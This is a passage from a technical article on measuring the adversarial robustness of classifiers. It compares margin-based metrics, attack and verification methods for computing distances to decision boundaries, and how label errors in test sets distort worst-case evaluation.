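The middle image looks like the original, while the one on the right has lost half of its line. Both classifiers have an error rate of zero, but at ε = 0.5 the linear one has a robust accuracy of 0% and the quadratic one 100%. The minimum signed margin distinguishes the classifiers as well as ρ_adv does because, for each classifier, all the images are equally far from the boundary and none are misclassified.

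No other linear classifier could have a larger minimum signed margin on these images. When two classes are equally common, a linear classifier's average signed margin is at most half the distance between the class means, because the average depends only on the difference between the means, measured along the weights. Here the means are 2√d·a apart, so the average is at most √d·a, and the minimum can't exceed the average.

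A linear classifier can raise its ρ_adv above the limit only by making errors. Dropping the signs of the margins raises their average, as it did for A, by twice the total depth of the errors divided by the number of objects, so deeper errors raise ρ_adv more. Fawzi and colleagues prove a corresponding bound, in which the highest possible ρ_adv rises with the error rate.

Whether more accurate classifiers have larger or smaller average distances depends on the classifiers compared. Fawzi and colleagues trained five support vector machines to tell handwritten fours from fives, and those with lower test error had a larger ρ_adv. The linear one had 7.0% error and a ρ_adv of 0.08, while the most accurate had 0.5% and 0.32. In contrast, Szegedy and colleagues report a linear model with 20% error whose average minimum distortion was 0.14, against 0.058 for a network with 1.64% error. A large average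 distance is therefore not evidence of a low error rate.

### Two ways to train for distance

Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, set out the two optimisation problems that researchers have commonly used to train robust classifiers. Let d(w, ξ) be the distance from an object ξ to the nearest input that the classifier w gets wrong. One problem minimises the probability that this distance is at most ε, and the other maximises its mean:

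```
minimise over w:   P[ d(w, ξ) ≤ ε ]
maximise over w:   E[ d(w, ξ) ]
```

A misclassified object has distance 0, so d is the signed margin with negative values replaced by 0. Minimising the probability is the same as maximising robust accuracy at ε, and is the more popular approach. Maximising the mean removes the need to choose ε, but Ho-Nguyen and Wright write that few people use it because, by the result of Fawzi and colleagues, a lower error rate leads to a lower mean distance. This overstates the result, which sets an upper limit on the mean distance but does not imply that the mean falls when the error rate falls, as the support vector machines show.

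A better reason to distrust the mean is that, even after negative margins are replaced by 0, a constant classifier has an infinite mean when half of its predictions are wrong. This is because the objects it gets right are infinitely far from an error.

Scionis and colleagues nevertheless propose a form of the mean. They rank classifiers by the area under the whole robustness curve. Each of n test objects with a positive margin m adds a strip of height 1/n and width m to this area, and errors add nothing, so the area equals the mean that Ho-Nguyen and Wright describe. It is 1.8 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.05 for C. Scionis and colleagues then divide each area by that of an imaginary classifier whose margin on each object is the largest that any candidate achieves. On the object that A gets wrong, the largest margin is B's 1.0, so the imaginary classifier has an area of 1.9. The scores are 95% for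 A, 42% for B and 3% for C. This ranking does not depend on ε, but it puts C last although C is the only classifier without errors, and A would score the same if its error had a margin of −0.01 instead of −3.0.

Ho-Nguyen and Wright also define η(w), the smallest distance from the boundary to any object that w classifies correctly. It is 2.0 for A, 1.0 for B and 0.05 for C. They prove that η(w) determines how fast the error rate can rise when the population of inputs shifts slightly. Suppose an adversary can move inputs by 0.05 on average and chooses which ones to move. Against A, the adversary does best by moving 2.5% of the inputs by 2.0 each, which raises the error rate from 10% to 12.5%. Against B, the same average movement allows the adversary to move 5% of the inputs by 1.0 each, which raises the error rate from 20% to 25%. Against C, it is enough to push every input across the boundary.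 The minimum signed margin would not reveal this weakness, because C has the highest value of the three, 0.05.

### Changed predictions that are not errors

Some robustness measures count every changed prediction as a successful attack. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) object to this in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, a study of paraphrases that change the output of a classifier for financial text. If the classifier has already misclassified a sentence, a paraphrase that changes the prediction may be "a correction rather than an attack". They therefore distinguish whether a prediction can change from whether it is wrong or can become wrong. These two conditions agree on correctly classified objects, apart from ties, and can differ on misclassified ones.

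At ε = 0.5, an attacker could change none of A's predictions, 20% of B's and all of C's. B's 20% are the two objects it gets wrong, so changing those predictions would be an improvement. A gets one object wrong, and the attacker can't change that prediction. The share of objects that are wrong or can become wrong is 10% for A, 20% for B and 100% for C, which is the share with signed margins at or below 0.5. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari measure the size of a change by how far the paraphrase moves in the representation of a second language model, so the distinction between changeable and wrong predictions doesn't depend on using a norm on the inputs.

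Changing an object can also alter its true class. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions of adversarial examples in the literature by whether they compare the new prediction with the old prediction (prediction change), the true class of the original object (corrupted instance), or the true class of the changed object (error region). These definitions agree if the classifier was right about the original object and small changes never alter the true class.

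Suppose the bearing classifier still predicts "faulty" above 5, but bearings are actually faulty only above 6. The table gives the smallest change that counts as a successful attack under each definition.

| Reading | True class | Prediction | Signed margin | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | healthy | healthy | +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5.8 | healthy | faulty | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
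| 6.5 | faulty | faulty | +1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

For the bearing at 6.5, a drop of just over 0.5 makes it healthy while the classifier still predicts "faulty", so an error is much closer than the signed margin of 1.5. A large signed margin is therefore good only if everything within that distance belongs to the same class. This is plausible for invisible changes to a photograph's pixels, but less so for distances as large as A's margins might be in a real application.

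Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition because it guarantees that the changed object is misclassified. Using this definition, they also show that in some settings the average object is close to an error even when the error rate is low. If all n-bit strings are equally likely, then for any classifier that gets 1% of them wrong, changing about 1.17√n bits on average is enough to reach an error. For n = 10,000, that is about 117 bits. They note that such results cover only specific distributions, not those that produce images or speech.

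### The worst object, the worst perturbation and the worst possible input

People use "worst case" for all of these, but *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) gives definitions that help to separate them. Each starts from a penalty for the prediction on one input. The expected risk is the average penalty over inputs as they occur. The adversarial risk is the average, over the same inputs, of the largest penalty within a distance ε of each input. The worst-case risk is the largest penalty over all inputs that can occur. Uesato and colleagues use the worst-case risk because a low average can hide a catastrophic failure.

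If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the expected risk is the error rate, and the adversarial risk is one minus the robust accuracy. The worst-case risk is then 1 for every classifier that gets any possible input wrong, so it can't distinguish between imperfect classifiers. If the penalty is instead the negative of the signed margin, the worst-case risk is the negative of the minimum signed margin over all possible inputs, and it can rank imperfect classifiers.

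The minimum over the test objects is an optimistic value, because adding more objects can lower it but never raise it. Uesato and colleagues explain that we can't search all possible inputs instead, because the search can take exponentially long in the number of measurements. It also requires knowing which inputs can occur and what their true classes are, which is what we wanted the classifier to learn. They use the adversarial risk as a substitute because a search near known objects is easier, and a small enough ε lets us assume that the true class stays the same. But the adversarial risk provides a guarantee only for those objects, not for the classifier as a whole.

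If the minimum signed margin is positive, no perturbation smaller than that margin can change the prediction for any test object. This guarantee covers the worst direction, where a much smaller perturbation may be enough to change the prediction than in a typical direction. Fawzi and colleagues calculated the difference for the linear classifier on line images with 2,500 pixels, again choosing a so that every image was 0.1 from the boundary. Random noise had to be at least 15 times that distance before more than 1% of random directions changed the prediction. A small margin is therefore a serious problem if someone is searching for the worst direction, but may matter little if the disturbances are accidental.

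It also matters whether the changed inputs can occur. Uesato and colleagues count only perturbed inputs that the data distribution can produce, whereas Fawzi and colleagues allow any perturbation. Suppose a system will only ever receive the line images. The linear classifier gets all of them right, so its worst-case risk for errors is 0. At ε = 0.2, its adversarial risk is also 0 by Uesato and colleagues' definition, because no other possible image lies that close, but its robust accuracy is 0% if any change to the pixels is allowed. The margin of 0.1 matters only if something, such as an attacker or a slightly darker camera, can produce images outside the original set.

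## Computing the distances

The computation needed to find an object's distance to the boundary depends on the boundary's shape. A tester can find the exact distance for linear classifiers, nearest-neighbour rules and tree ensembles, though each takes more computation than the one before. For neural networks, a tester can usually find only a range that contains the distance.

### Classifiers that allow an exact answer

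For a linear classifier, the formula given earlier (the gap between two scores divided by the dual norm of the weights) gives the distance from an object to the edge of its region. The distance from a misclassified object to a correct prediction is a little harder to compute when there are several classes, because flat boundaries, one for each rival class, enclose the region where the classifier predicts the true class. Finding the nearest point in that region is a quadratic program in the Euclidean norm and a linear program in the maximum or sum norm. Standard software solves both exactly.

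A nearest-neighbour rule stores its training objects and gives each new input the class of the closest one. Suppose it has stored an object of class 1 at (0, 0) and two objects of class 2 at (4, 0) and (0, 6), and that a test object of class 1 lies at (1, 0). The points equally far from (0, 0) and (4, 0) form a line 1 unit from the test object, and the points equally far from (0, 0) and (0, 6) form a line 3 units away. In general, if a is the stored object closest to x and b is a stored object of another class, the Euclidean distance from x to their dividing line is

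```
(‖x − b‖² − ‖x − a‖²) / (2‖a − b‖)
```

This is a lower bound on how far x must move before b becomes its closest stored object, because a third stored object might be closer at the dividing line. Finding the exact distance takes one quadratic program for each b. We can skip most of them by starting with the smallest lower bound and stopping once the next lower bound exceeds the smallest exact distance found. In the example, (0, 0) and (4, 0) are the closest stored objects at the point (2, 0), so the distance of 1 is exact. We don't need to solve the program for (0, 6), because its lower bound is 3. If the rule takes a vote among several neighbours, the number of regions to check grows quickly with the number of neighbours.

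A decision tree tests one measurement at a time, and each sequence of results ends in a leaf with a predicted class. The inputs that reach a leaf form a box. If a leaf requires the first measurement to be above 5 and the second below 2, the measurements of an object at (3, 6) have to change by 2 and 4 to reach the box, so its distance from the box is about 4.47 in the Euclidean norm and 4 in the maximum norm. For a single tree, we calculate this distance for every leaf with a different class and take the smallest.

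An ensemble adds up the outputs of many trees, so its prediction depends on a combination of leaves, one from each tree. The number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of trees. No known method avoids this in every case, because an ensemble can encode 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether any assignment of yes/no variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. A tree with three questions can check one condition and output 1 if it holds. An ensemble with one such tree per condition reaches the full total only when the input satisfies every condition, so finding out whether any input reaches that total solves the problem. Exact search works for many ensembles because it can rule out large groups of combinations at once, but its running time is hard to predict.

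### Why neural networks are harder

Neural networks can encode the same problem. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a yearly contest between verifiers, programs that either prove a property of a network or find a counterexample. One benchmark turns random 3-SAT formulas into networks with a single hidden layer. Half of each network checks the formula, and the other half rejects any input that contains values other than zero and one. The network therefore accepts some input if and only if the formula has a solution.

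Suppose a classifier assigns the accepted inputs to one class and all others to another. Every input made up of zeros and ones lies exactly 0.5 from the point (0.5, 0.5, …, 0.5) in the maximum norm, so a method that always computed the minimal perturbation of that point quickly could solve every 3-SAT problem quickly. Computing the distance is therefore NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in all cases. According to Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, exact solvers are practical only up to about 100,000 activations, a limit they take from work published in 2019.

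### Upper bounds from attacks

A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest change that makes a prediction wrong. Scionis and colleagues built one by adapting an older attack that works at a fixed size ε. It first computes the gradient, the rate at which the scores change with each measurement, and uses it to estimate the distance as if the boundary were flat. For the linear classifier with a score of 20 and weights of length 5, this estimate would be exactly 4. If the boundary is curved, the estimate is only a starting point. The attack then moves the input, within the estimated radius, in a direction that reduces the true class's lead. If the prediction becomes wrong, the attack stores the change and shrinks the radius. Otherwise, it widens the radius. After up to 500 steps, it returns the smallest change it found that makes the prediction wrong.

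An attack finds an input with a different prediction, so the distance to that input is an upper bound on the true distance to the boundary. The boundary may be closer, because the search can stop at a point that is closest only among nearby points.

Attacks designed to measure robust accuracy at a fixed ε are often poor at measuring distance. Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024), in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, tested the attacks in a popular software library on CIFAR-10 photographs. Some used up the whole budget even after the prediction had changed, so they couldn't be used to measure distance. Others stopped early but returned large or erratic distances. Siedel and colleagues moved each image in small steps and stopped at the first change of prediction. Large steps gave distances that were too high and clustered at a few values.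 The team settled on steps of 0.0003 in the maximum norm for pixels between 0 and 1, although the smallest change an ordinary image file can store is about 0.004. They also ran a second attack on each image and kept the smaller distance. The best second attack in the Euclidean norm took about 40 times as long as their own.

Scionis and colleagues took the idea of combining attacks further. They attacked 30 robustly trained classifiers, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for the larger ImageNet photographs, using 1,000 images for each. Their pool contained seven kinds of attack, which they also restarted from random points and aimed at the nine most likely wrong classes. The smallest distance that any attack in the pool finds for an image is its distance on what they call the attack frontier. They then score an attack by how close its robustness curve comes to the curve of the frontier:

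```
optimality = (a·E − area under the attack's curve)
             / (a·E − area under the frontier's curve)
```

Here a is the ordinary accuracy, E is the smallest ε at which the frontier's robust accuracy reaches zero, and both areas cover ε from 0 to E. An attack that matches the frontier everywhere scores 1.

Running the whole pool takes many queries, where one query is one forward or backward pass through the network, so Scionis and colleagues built ensembles that need fewer. They repeatedly added whichever attack raised the average optimality most per query, stopping at budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. They chose the ensembles on 17 classifiers and tested them on the other 13. With 12,000 queries, average optimality on the test classifiers was 98.9% in the sum norm and 99.6% in both the Euclidean and the maximum norm. AutoAttack, the usual benchmark, is a fixed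 set of four attacks. The ensembles matched or beat its optimality on all 13 classifiers in the sum norm, 12 in the Euclidean norm and 10 in the maximum norm.

These percentages are weak evidence that an attack finds the minimum signed margin accurately. The frontier contains only the best distances that the pool found, so an attack can score 1 and still miss a closer boundary. The score also averages over images. Suppose a classifier gets 1,000 objects right, and the frontier distances are 2.0 for 499 of them, 1.0 for 500 and 0.1 for the last. An attack that matches the frontier on the first 999 but returns 1.0 for the last has an optimality of 99.8%, but it reports a minimum of 1.0 instead of 0.1.

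The study also gives every misclassified object a distance of 0, so to find the negative margins a tester has to search separately for the nearest point that the classifier assigns to the true class. I would not assume that an attack with high optimality on correct predictions is equally good at correcting errors.

### Lower bounds from verification

A verifier takes a test object and a size ε and tries to prove that no change up to that size alters the prediction. If it succeeds, the distance is at least ε.

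To see how such a proof works, suppose a network has a single input x, and the true class leads its only rival by 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The lead equals 1.5 − |x|, so a test object at x = 0 lies 1.5 from the boundary. A simple verifier works out a range for each unit separately. If x can move up to ε from 0, each ReLU lies between 0 and ε, so the lead is at least 1.5 − 2ε. This proves that the prediction is stable for every ε below 0.75, half the true distance. The proof falls short because it allows both units to equal ε at once, which can't happen.

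We can fix this by splitting the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0, the second ReLU is 0 and the lead is at least 1.5 − ε. If x is negative, the first ReLU is 0 and we get the same bound. Together the two cases prove stability up to the true distance of 1.5. A network with N such units can have up to 2^N cases, which is why verifiers often run out of time. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best tools combine this splitting with linear bounds, which track how each unit depends on the input and are therefore tighter than separate ranges for each unit.

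Each verifier run tests one ε, so finding a distance takes several runs. If an attack has changed the predicted class at distance 0.3, the tester can try 0.15, then 0.075 or 0.225 depending on the result, and keep halving the range. Five conclusive runs narrow it to about 0.01. For a misclassified object, the verifier instead has to prove that no input within ε gets the true class.

α,β-CROWN won the 2026 competition, whose organisers presented the results in July. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. A deliberately simple program that runs an attack and then computes bounds without splitting cases found 544 proofs, far fewer than α,β-CROWN. Many of the problems concern aircraft controllers, power grids or other systems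 that aren't classifiers, and the time limits were often short, so the overall success rate is a poor guide to how the tools would do on a particular classifier.

Figures for full test sets are closer to what a tester would need. Before the competition, one of its organisers ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each of six image classifiers, at one ε per classifier and with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems (5%). The classifier with the most timeouts had 1,433 (14.3%), which would take more than 16 days to run one after another on one machine, for a single ε. The developers had also trained these networks to make proofs easier, so ordinary networks of the same size would probably be harder to verify.

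Verifiers sometimes give wrong answers too. The competition awards 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. It counted one wrong answer or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, 58 for nnenum, 94 for NeuralSAT and none for Vibecheck. Rounding can also make a proof unreliable near the boundary, because proofs usually assume exact arithmetic and computers run the network with rounded numbers. If a verified distance decides which object is the worst, it is sensible to check it with a second verifier.

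Some methods estimate a lower bound without proving it. The CLEVER score samples points around an object, uses their gradients to estimate how fast the gap between two of the classifier's scores can change, and divides the gap by that rate. Siedel and colleagues compared CLEVER scores with attack distances on 500 CIFAR-10 images. With the settings that used the most computation, which took between 18 and 33 hours, the CLEVER score exceeded the attack distance for 14% to 17% of the images in the Euclidean norm, depending on the classifier. With the settings that used the least, it did so for over 36%. All of these scores are too high to be lower bounds, because the true distance is at most the attack distance. Other scores may also be too high, because the true distance can be smaller than the attack distance. CLEVER scores are therefore unsuitable for ruling objects out.

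Most robustness problems in the competition use the maximum norm. A proof of robustness within some radius in that norm also proves robustness within the same Euclidean radius, but for images the true Euclidean distance to the decision boundary can be many times larger.

### Which way the errors go

Suppose an object's true distance is 0.2, an attack finds an upper bound of 0.3, and a verifier proves a lower bound of 0.1. How these errors affect the signed margin depends on whether the prediction is correct.

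| Object | True signed margin | Using the attack distance | Using the verified distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | +0.2 | +0.3, too good | +0.1, too bad |
| Misclassified | −0.2 | −0.3, too bad | −0.1, too good |

If a classifier makes no errors, its minimum signed margin lies between the smallest verified distance and the smallest attack distance. If it makes errors, the minimum depends only on the misclassified objects, and lies between minus the largest attack distance and minus the largest verified distance among them. To avoid overstating the margin, a tester should therefore use verified distances when there are no errors and attack distances when there are.

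Failed searches also distort the minimum much more when the classifier makes errors. Suppose 100 objects are all 0.2 from the boundary, and an attack finds this distance for 99 of them but gets stuck at 1.5 for the last. If all 100 are correctly classified, the reported minimum is still 0.2. If all are misclassified, the reported minimum is −1.5, from the object on which the search failed, because taking the largest of many upper bounds favours the loosest of them. Since most classifiers make some errors on a large test set, weak attacks usually make the minimum look too low, whereas they make robust accuracy look too high.

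For correct predictions, a search that misses the nearest boundary point may still find one almost as close. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, looked for the boundary around 100 correctly classified images in many perpendicular directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, so an attack can end at many points that are nearly as close as the nearest one. They measured these distances with an attack, so their values are upper bounds. They did not study misclassified images, where the correct region may lie in only a few directions.

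Scionis and colleagues suggest attacking a new classifier first with the ensemble that uses the fewest queries. More queries can only lower its robustness curve, so if the curve is already below that of an established classifier, the tester can reject the new one without running more. This shortcut does not work for the minimum signed margin of a classifier with errors, because more queries can only raise the estimate. A run with few queries can show that such a classifier is good enough, but not that it is too poor. We can be sure that one classifier has a larger minimum than another only if the ranges for the two minimums don't overlap.

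### Leaving out objects that cannot be the worst

A tester rarely needs to compute every distance. The tester first runs the classifier on all test objects and lists its errors. If there are any, only the misclassified objects need measuring, because their margins are negative and a positive margin can't be the minimum. For a classifier with a 1% error rate on 10,000 objects, that means computing 100 distances.

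We want the largest distance among the errors, so we can discard any object whose attack distance is smaller than the largest verified distance found so far. Suppose three misclassified objects have attack distances of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, and verified distances of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.25. The first object is at least 0.6 from a correct prediction, while the other two are at most 0.5 and 0.3 away, so we can discard them. The minimum signed margin must lie between −0.8 and −0.6, and only the first object needs more work.

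If the classifier makes no errors on the test set, the minimum signed margin is the smallest distance from any test object to the decision boundary. To find it, the tester attacks every object, notes the smallest attack distance, and discards each object whose verified distance is larger, since that object cannot be the closest to the boundary.

| Object | Attack distance | Cheap verified distance |
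|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

The smallest attack distance is 0.4, so the tester can rule out objects 1 and 4. The tester then runs a stronger verifier on the others at ε = 0.4. It proves object 3 stable, which rules that object out too, and finds a counterexample for object 5 at a distance of 0.35, which the attack had missed. The tester checks objects 2 and 5 again just below 0.35, now the smallest known distance. If the verifier proves both stable, the minimum is 0.35 and the worst object is number 5, which had the largest attack distance at the start.

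An object can be dropped without computing its exact distance. One proof at the current smallest distance is enough, and that proof stays valid if the smallest distance later falls. If the verifier runs out of time on some object, the result is a range whose lower end is the smallest verified distance among the remaining objects. All the attacks and proofs must use the same norm and the same limits on the measurements.

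### Using score margins to choose where to start

The procedure is faster if the tester starts with the objects likely to be worst, and the classifier's scores may indicate which those are. An object's score margin is the gap between its highest and second-highest scores, which a single run of the classifier provides. Ngnawé and colleagues call a classifier margin-consistent if its score margins rank objects in the same order as their distances to the boundary. They prove that a classifier is margin-consistent if and only if, for every ε, some cut-off on the score margin separates the objects closer than ε to the boundary from the rest.

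They tested the idea on 32 robustly trained networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes, and used an attack to estimate the distances of 10,000 test images. They compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The correlation was between 0.68 and 0.85 for 30 of the networks, so the rankings agreed on roughly 84% to 93% of pairs. It was 0.28 and 0.43 for the other two.

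Ngnawé and colleagues chose a score-margin cut-off that caught 95% of the images with a distance of at most 8/255 in the maximum norm. For the 30 networks, this cut-off also flagged between 12% and 33% of the images further away, but for the other two it flagged about 83%. Those two were trained with methods designed to increase distances in the input space directly. Two networks are too few to show that such training is the cause, but score margins may be least reliable for classifiers trained this way. Training a small extra network on the features of 5,000 images with known attack distances raised the two correlations to 0.57 and 0.62.

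Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that the ranking is preserved when the network's features preserve distances near each object, up to a common scale. A Lipschitz constant isn't enough, because it only limits how fast the features can change. They warn that very long training may destroy this property by squeezing the features of each class together. They did not test images from outside the original data sets. For ordinary networks, the distances are often so small that ranking them is of little use.

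Even a correlation of 0.85 describes typical pairs, whereas the minimum depends on one extreme object. A tester should therefore use score margins to decide which objects to attack first, and discard an object only when a proven bound justifies it. When an object is misclassified and there are three or more classes, the gap between the two highest scores relates to the distance out of the wrong region, and the true class may be neither of those two. The gap between the scores of the predicted and true classes seems a more natural guide to the distance to a correct prediction, but Ngnawé and colleagues didn't test it.

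### Checking whether an attack is too weak

Attack distances can be badly wrong when a classifier makes the search difficult. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues re-examined several published defences against adversarial examples. Two had kept 75% of images correct under the attacks in their original evaluations, but stronger attacks reduced this to below 10% for one and 0% for the other. The accuracy of a third defence, which relied on randomness, fell from 36% to below 1%. For adversarial training, the upper limit on robust accuracy stayed at 47%.

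Many of the defences had made the gradient useless without moving the boundary farther from the images. Uesato and colleagues therefore used an attack that needs no gradient. It generates a random pattern of small shifts up or down for every pixel, runs the classifier on the image with the pattern added and with it subtracted, and uses the difference between the results to estimate which way to move. Averaging over many patterns makes the estimate more reliable. They call the gap between the true risk and the risk that an attack measures the "obscurity" of the classifier. Obscurity raises the measured minimum signed margin of a classifier without errors, but it can lower that of a classifier with errors, since an attack may overlook a small change that would correct a mistake.

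More recent evaluations agree much better with each other. Scionis and colleagues compared their largest ensemble with AutoAttack on the 13 classifiers they had held out, using the benchmark's reference value of ε. In the maximum norm, robust accuracy was 0.2 percentage points lower under AutoAttack on average. In the Euclidean norm, it was 1.5 points lower under their ensemble on average, and for one ImageNet classifier the ensemble reduced it from 20.3% to 15.5%. However, their pool contains only gradient-based attacks, and they warn that it can't faithfully evaluate defences that hide gradients, so the check that Uesato and colleagues introduced is still necessary.

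In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded every step of an attack on 3,000 correctly classified images of clothing for each of several small networks. The rise of the training loss and the agreement between successive gradients, which people use to judge whether an attack is working, looked similar for adversarially trained networks whose robust accuracy differed substantially. The number of steps before the prediction failed separated the networks more clearly. This was a small study of one simple architecture, but it gives a reason not to accept an attack distance merely because the loss curve looks normal.

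Better checks test the distance itself. The tester can repeat the search with smaller steps, more steps and new starting points, and see whether the distance keeps falling. An attack that doesn't use gradients should not find a closer point. Running the same attack code on a linear classifier, where a formula gives the exact distance, will reveal simple programming mistakes. These checks can't prove that no closer point exists; only a verified bound can. The verification competition includes networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples that standard attacks struggle to find. A tester who can't verify every object should verify the few that could still be the worst.

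## Checking the worst object and choosing a less fragile summary

Once a tester has found the worst object, the next step is to look at it. A large negative margin can mean that the classifier fails badly on an object it should handle, or that the object has the wrong label. If the label is wrong, the classifier may well be right, and the minimum signed margin penalises it more the further the object lies inside the correct region.

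Suppose this has happened with the object that A gets wrong, and that there are only two classes. Correcting the label changes A's margin on the object from −3.0 to +3.0 and raises A's minimum margin from −3.0 to 2.0, the margin of the other nine objects. The correction also affects B and C, which are tested on the same objects. Both had predicted the wrong label, so B's margin on this object changes from 1.0 to −1.0 and C's from 0.05 to −0.05.

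| Classifier | Error rate, original label | Error rate, corrected label | Minimum, original label | Minimum, corrected label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0% | −3.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 20% | 30% | −0.1 | −1.0 |
| C | 0% | 10% | 0.05 | −0.05 |

Correcting one label moves A from last place to first and shows that B's minimum margin is ten times as far below zero as it seemed. Inspecting B's worst object would not have revealed this, because the mislabelled object looked like one of B's successes. Testers comparing classifiers should therefore inspect the worst objects of every candidate and apply each label correction to all the classifiers.

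### What can be wrong with the worst object

A wrong label is the simplest problem, because the tester can correct it and recompute the margins. An ambiguous object is harder, because more than one label is defensible. ImageNet, a benchmark for image classifiers, gives each photograph one of 1,000 labels. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) shows a photograph labelled "computer mouse" that also contains a keyboard, a desk and a mobile phone. A classifier that predicts "desk" has hardly made a mistake. The tester can accept every class that is present and make the margin positive if the predicted class is one of them. The size of the margin is then the distance to the nearest input where the prediction enters or leaves the accepted group. If there are two classes and nobody can tell which is right, an object 3.0 from the boundary has a margin of either +3.0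 or −3.0, and the tester can report the minimum margin under each label.

An object can also be corrupted, like a bearing whose reading is 0 because its sensor cable came loose. Such an object should stay in the test if the same fault can happen in use, because the classifier will have to deal with it there, and should be removed otherwise.

Finally, the object may lie outside the intended use, such as a bearing from a machine that the workshop never services. Volkov and colleagues found that 3.8% of the 50,000 ImageNet images that researchers use for testing contain nothing from any of the 1,000 classes, so every possible prediction is wrong. Removing such images is reasonable, but "outside the intended use" is also the easiest excuse for removing a real failure, because almost any object that the classifier gets badly wrong looks untypical afterwards.

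### How often test labels are wrong

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a classifier's predictions to estimate how many labels were wrong in each of ten widely used test sets. They flagged that many objects in each set, starting with the lowest "normalised margin", which is the score margin for the object's given label, computed from probabilities. Five crowd workers checked each flagged object, or each of a sample of flagged objects in the largest sets. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

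"Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks" estimates that, on average across ten test sets, at least 3.3% of labels are wrong. The estimates are 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.54% for CIFAR-10, 5.8% for ImageNet and 10.1% for QuickDraw (sketches).

Even low rates of label error matter when the criterion depends on one object. If label errors occur independently at MNIST's rate, a test set of 1,000 objects has a 78% chance of containing at least one. At CIFAR-10's rate, the chance is over 99%. One wrong label in 1,000 changes the error rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, but it alone can determine the minimum signed margin. Northcutt and colleagues found that removing the label errors from ImageNet hardly changed the ranking of 34 classifiers by accuracy. This is reassuring for people who use the error rate, but it doesn't show that rankings by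 the minimum are similarly stable.

The rates are also too low, because the method misses some errors. Experts reviewed a sample of ImageNet images and spent 67 seconds on each, compared with five seconds for the crowd workers. They found a problem with 16% of the images that the method had not flagged, which suggests a total closer to 20%. Volkov and colleagues have since had seven trained annotators relabel all 50,000 images, with suggestions from several AI models. They put the share of wrong labels at about 12% and found that a third of the images show objects from more than one class.

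### Why the worst object is especially suspect

Wrong labels are much more common among the objects that classifiers fail on. Guo (2026) measured this in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, using the new ImageNet labels and 103 public classifiers. Guo found wrong labels on 11.1% of all the images, 28% of those that ResNet-50, a standard network, gets wrong, and 61% of those that all 66 classifiers in the study's main group get wrong. Of the images that all 66 get wrong, another 26% have a correct label but show objects from several classes. Only 11% are correctly labelled images of a single object, which is the kind of failure a worst-case test is meant to find.

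CIFAR-10 shows the same pattern, although less than 1% of its labels are wrong. In one of Guo's strictest selections, 7 of the 13 images were mislabelled.

Guo selected images by counting failures, and 61% of their labels were wrong. Choosing the images whose labels received the lowest average probability gave almost the same result, with 58% wrong. Northcutt and colleagues search for label errors in much the same way. Neither study measured distances to the boundary, but the reasoning should carry over, because a mislabelled object deep inside its true class's region has a very negative signed margin for any classifier that recognises it.

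This does not justify deleting the lowest-margin objects automatically. Crowd workers judged that 2,524 of the 5,440 ImageNet images Northcutt and colleagues flagged as possible label errors were correctly labelled, as were 221 of the 275 flagged in CIFAR-10. Guo examined the 5,735 ImageNet images that at least 50 of 66 classifiers get wrong, and two independent relabellings agree that 444 of them show only the class on the label. Another 36 classifiers got just 44% of these 444 images right. Their errors on these images are genuine failures, and a filter that removed the images classifiers most often get wrong would have removed these too.

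### Who should check the label

One person's opinion is not enough to check a label. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) picks one label at random from the roughly 51 that people gave each CIFAR-10 test image, and 5.1% of the picked labels are wrong. That is about six times the 0.8% error rate that Guo gives for the original labels, so a single annotator who relabelled the whole test set would probably make the labels worse.

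If three people label each object and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong falls to about 0.8%. But people often make the same mistake. One ImageNet photograph labeled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, which looks almost identical to anyone but an expert. Volkov and colleagues established this by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. A vote among laypeople could easily have confirmed the wrong label.

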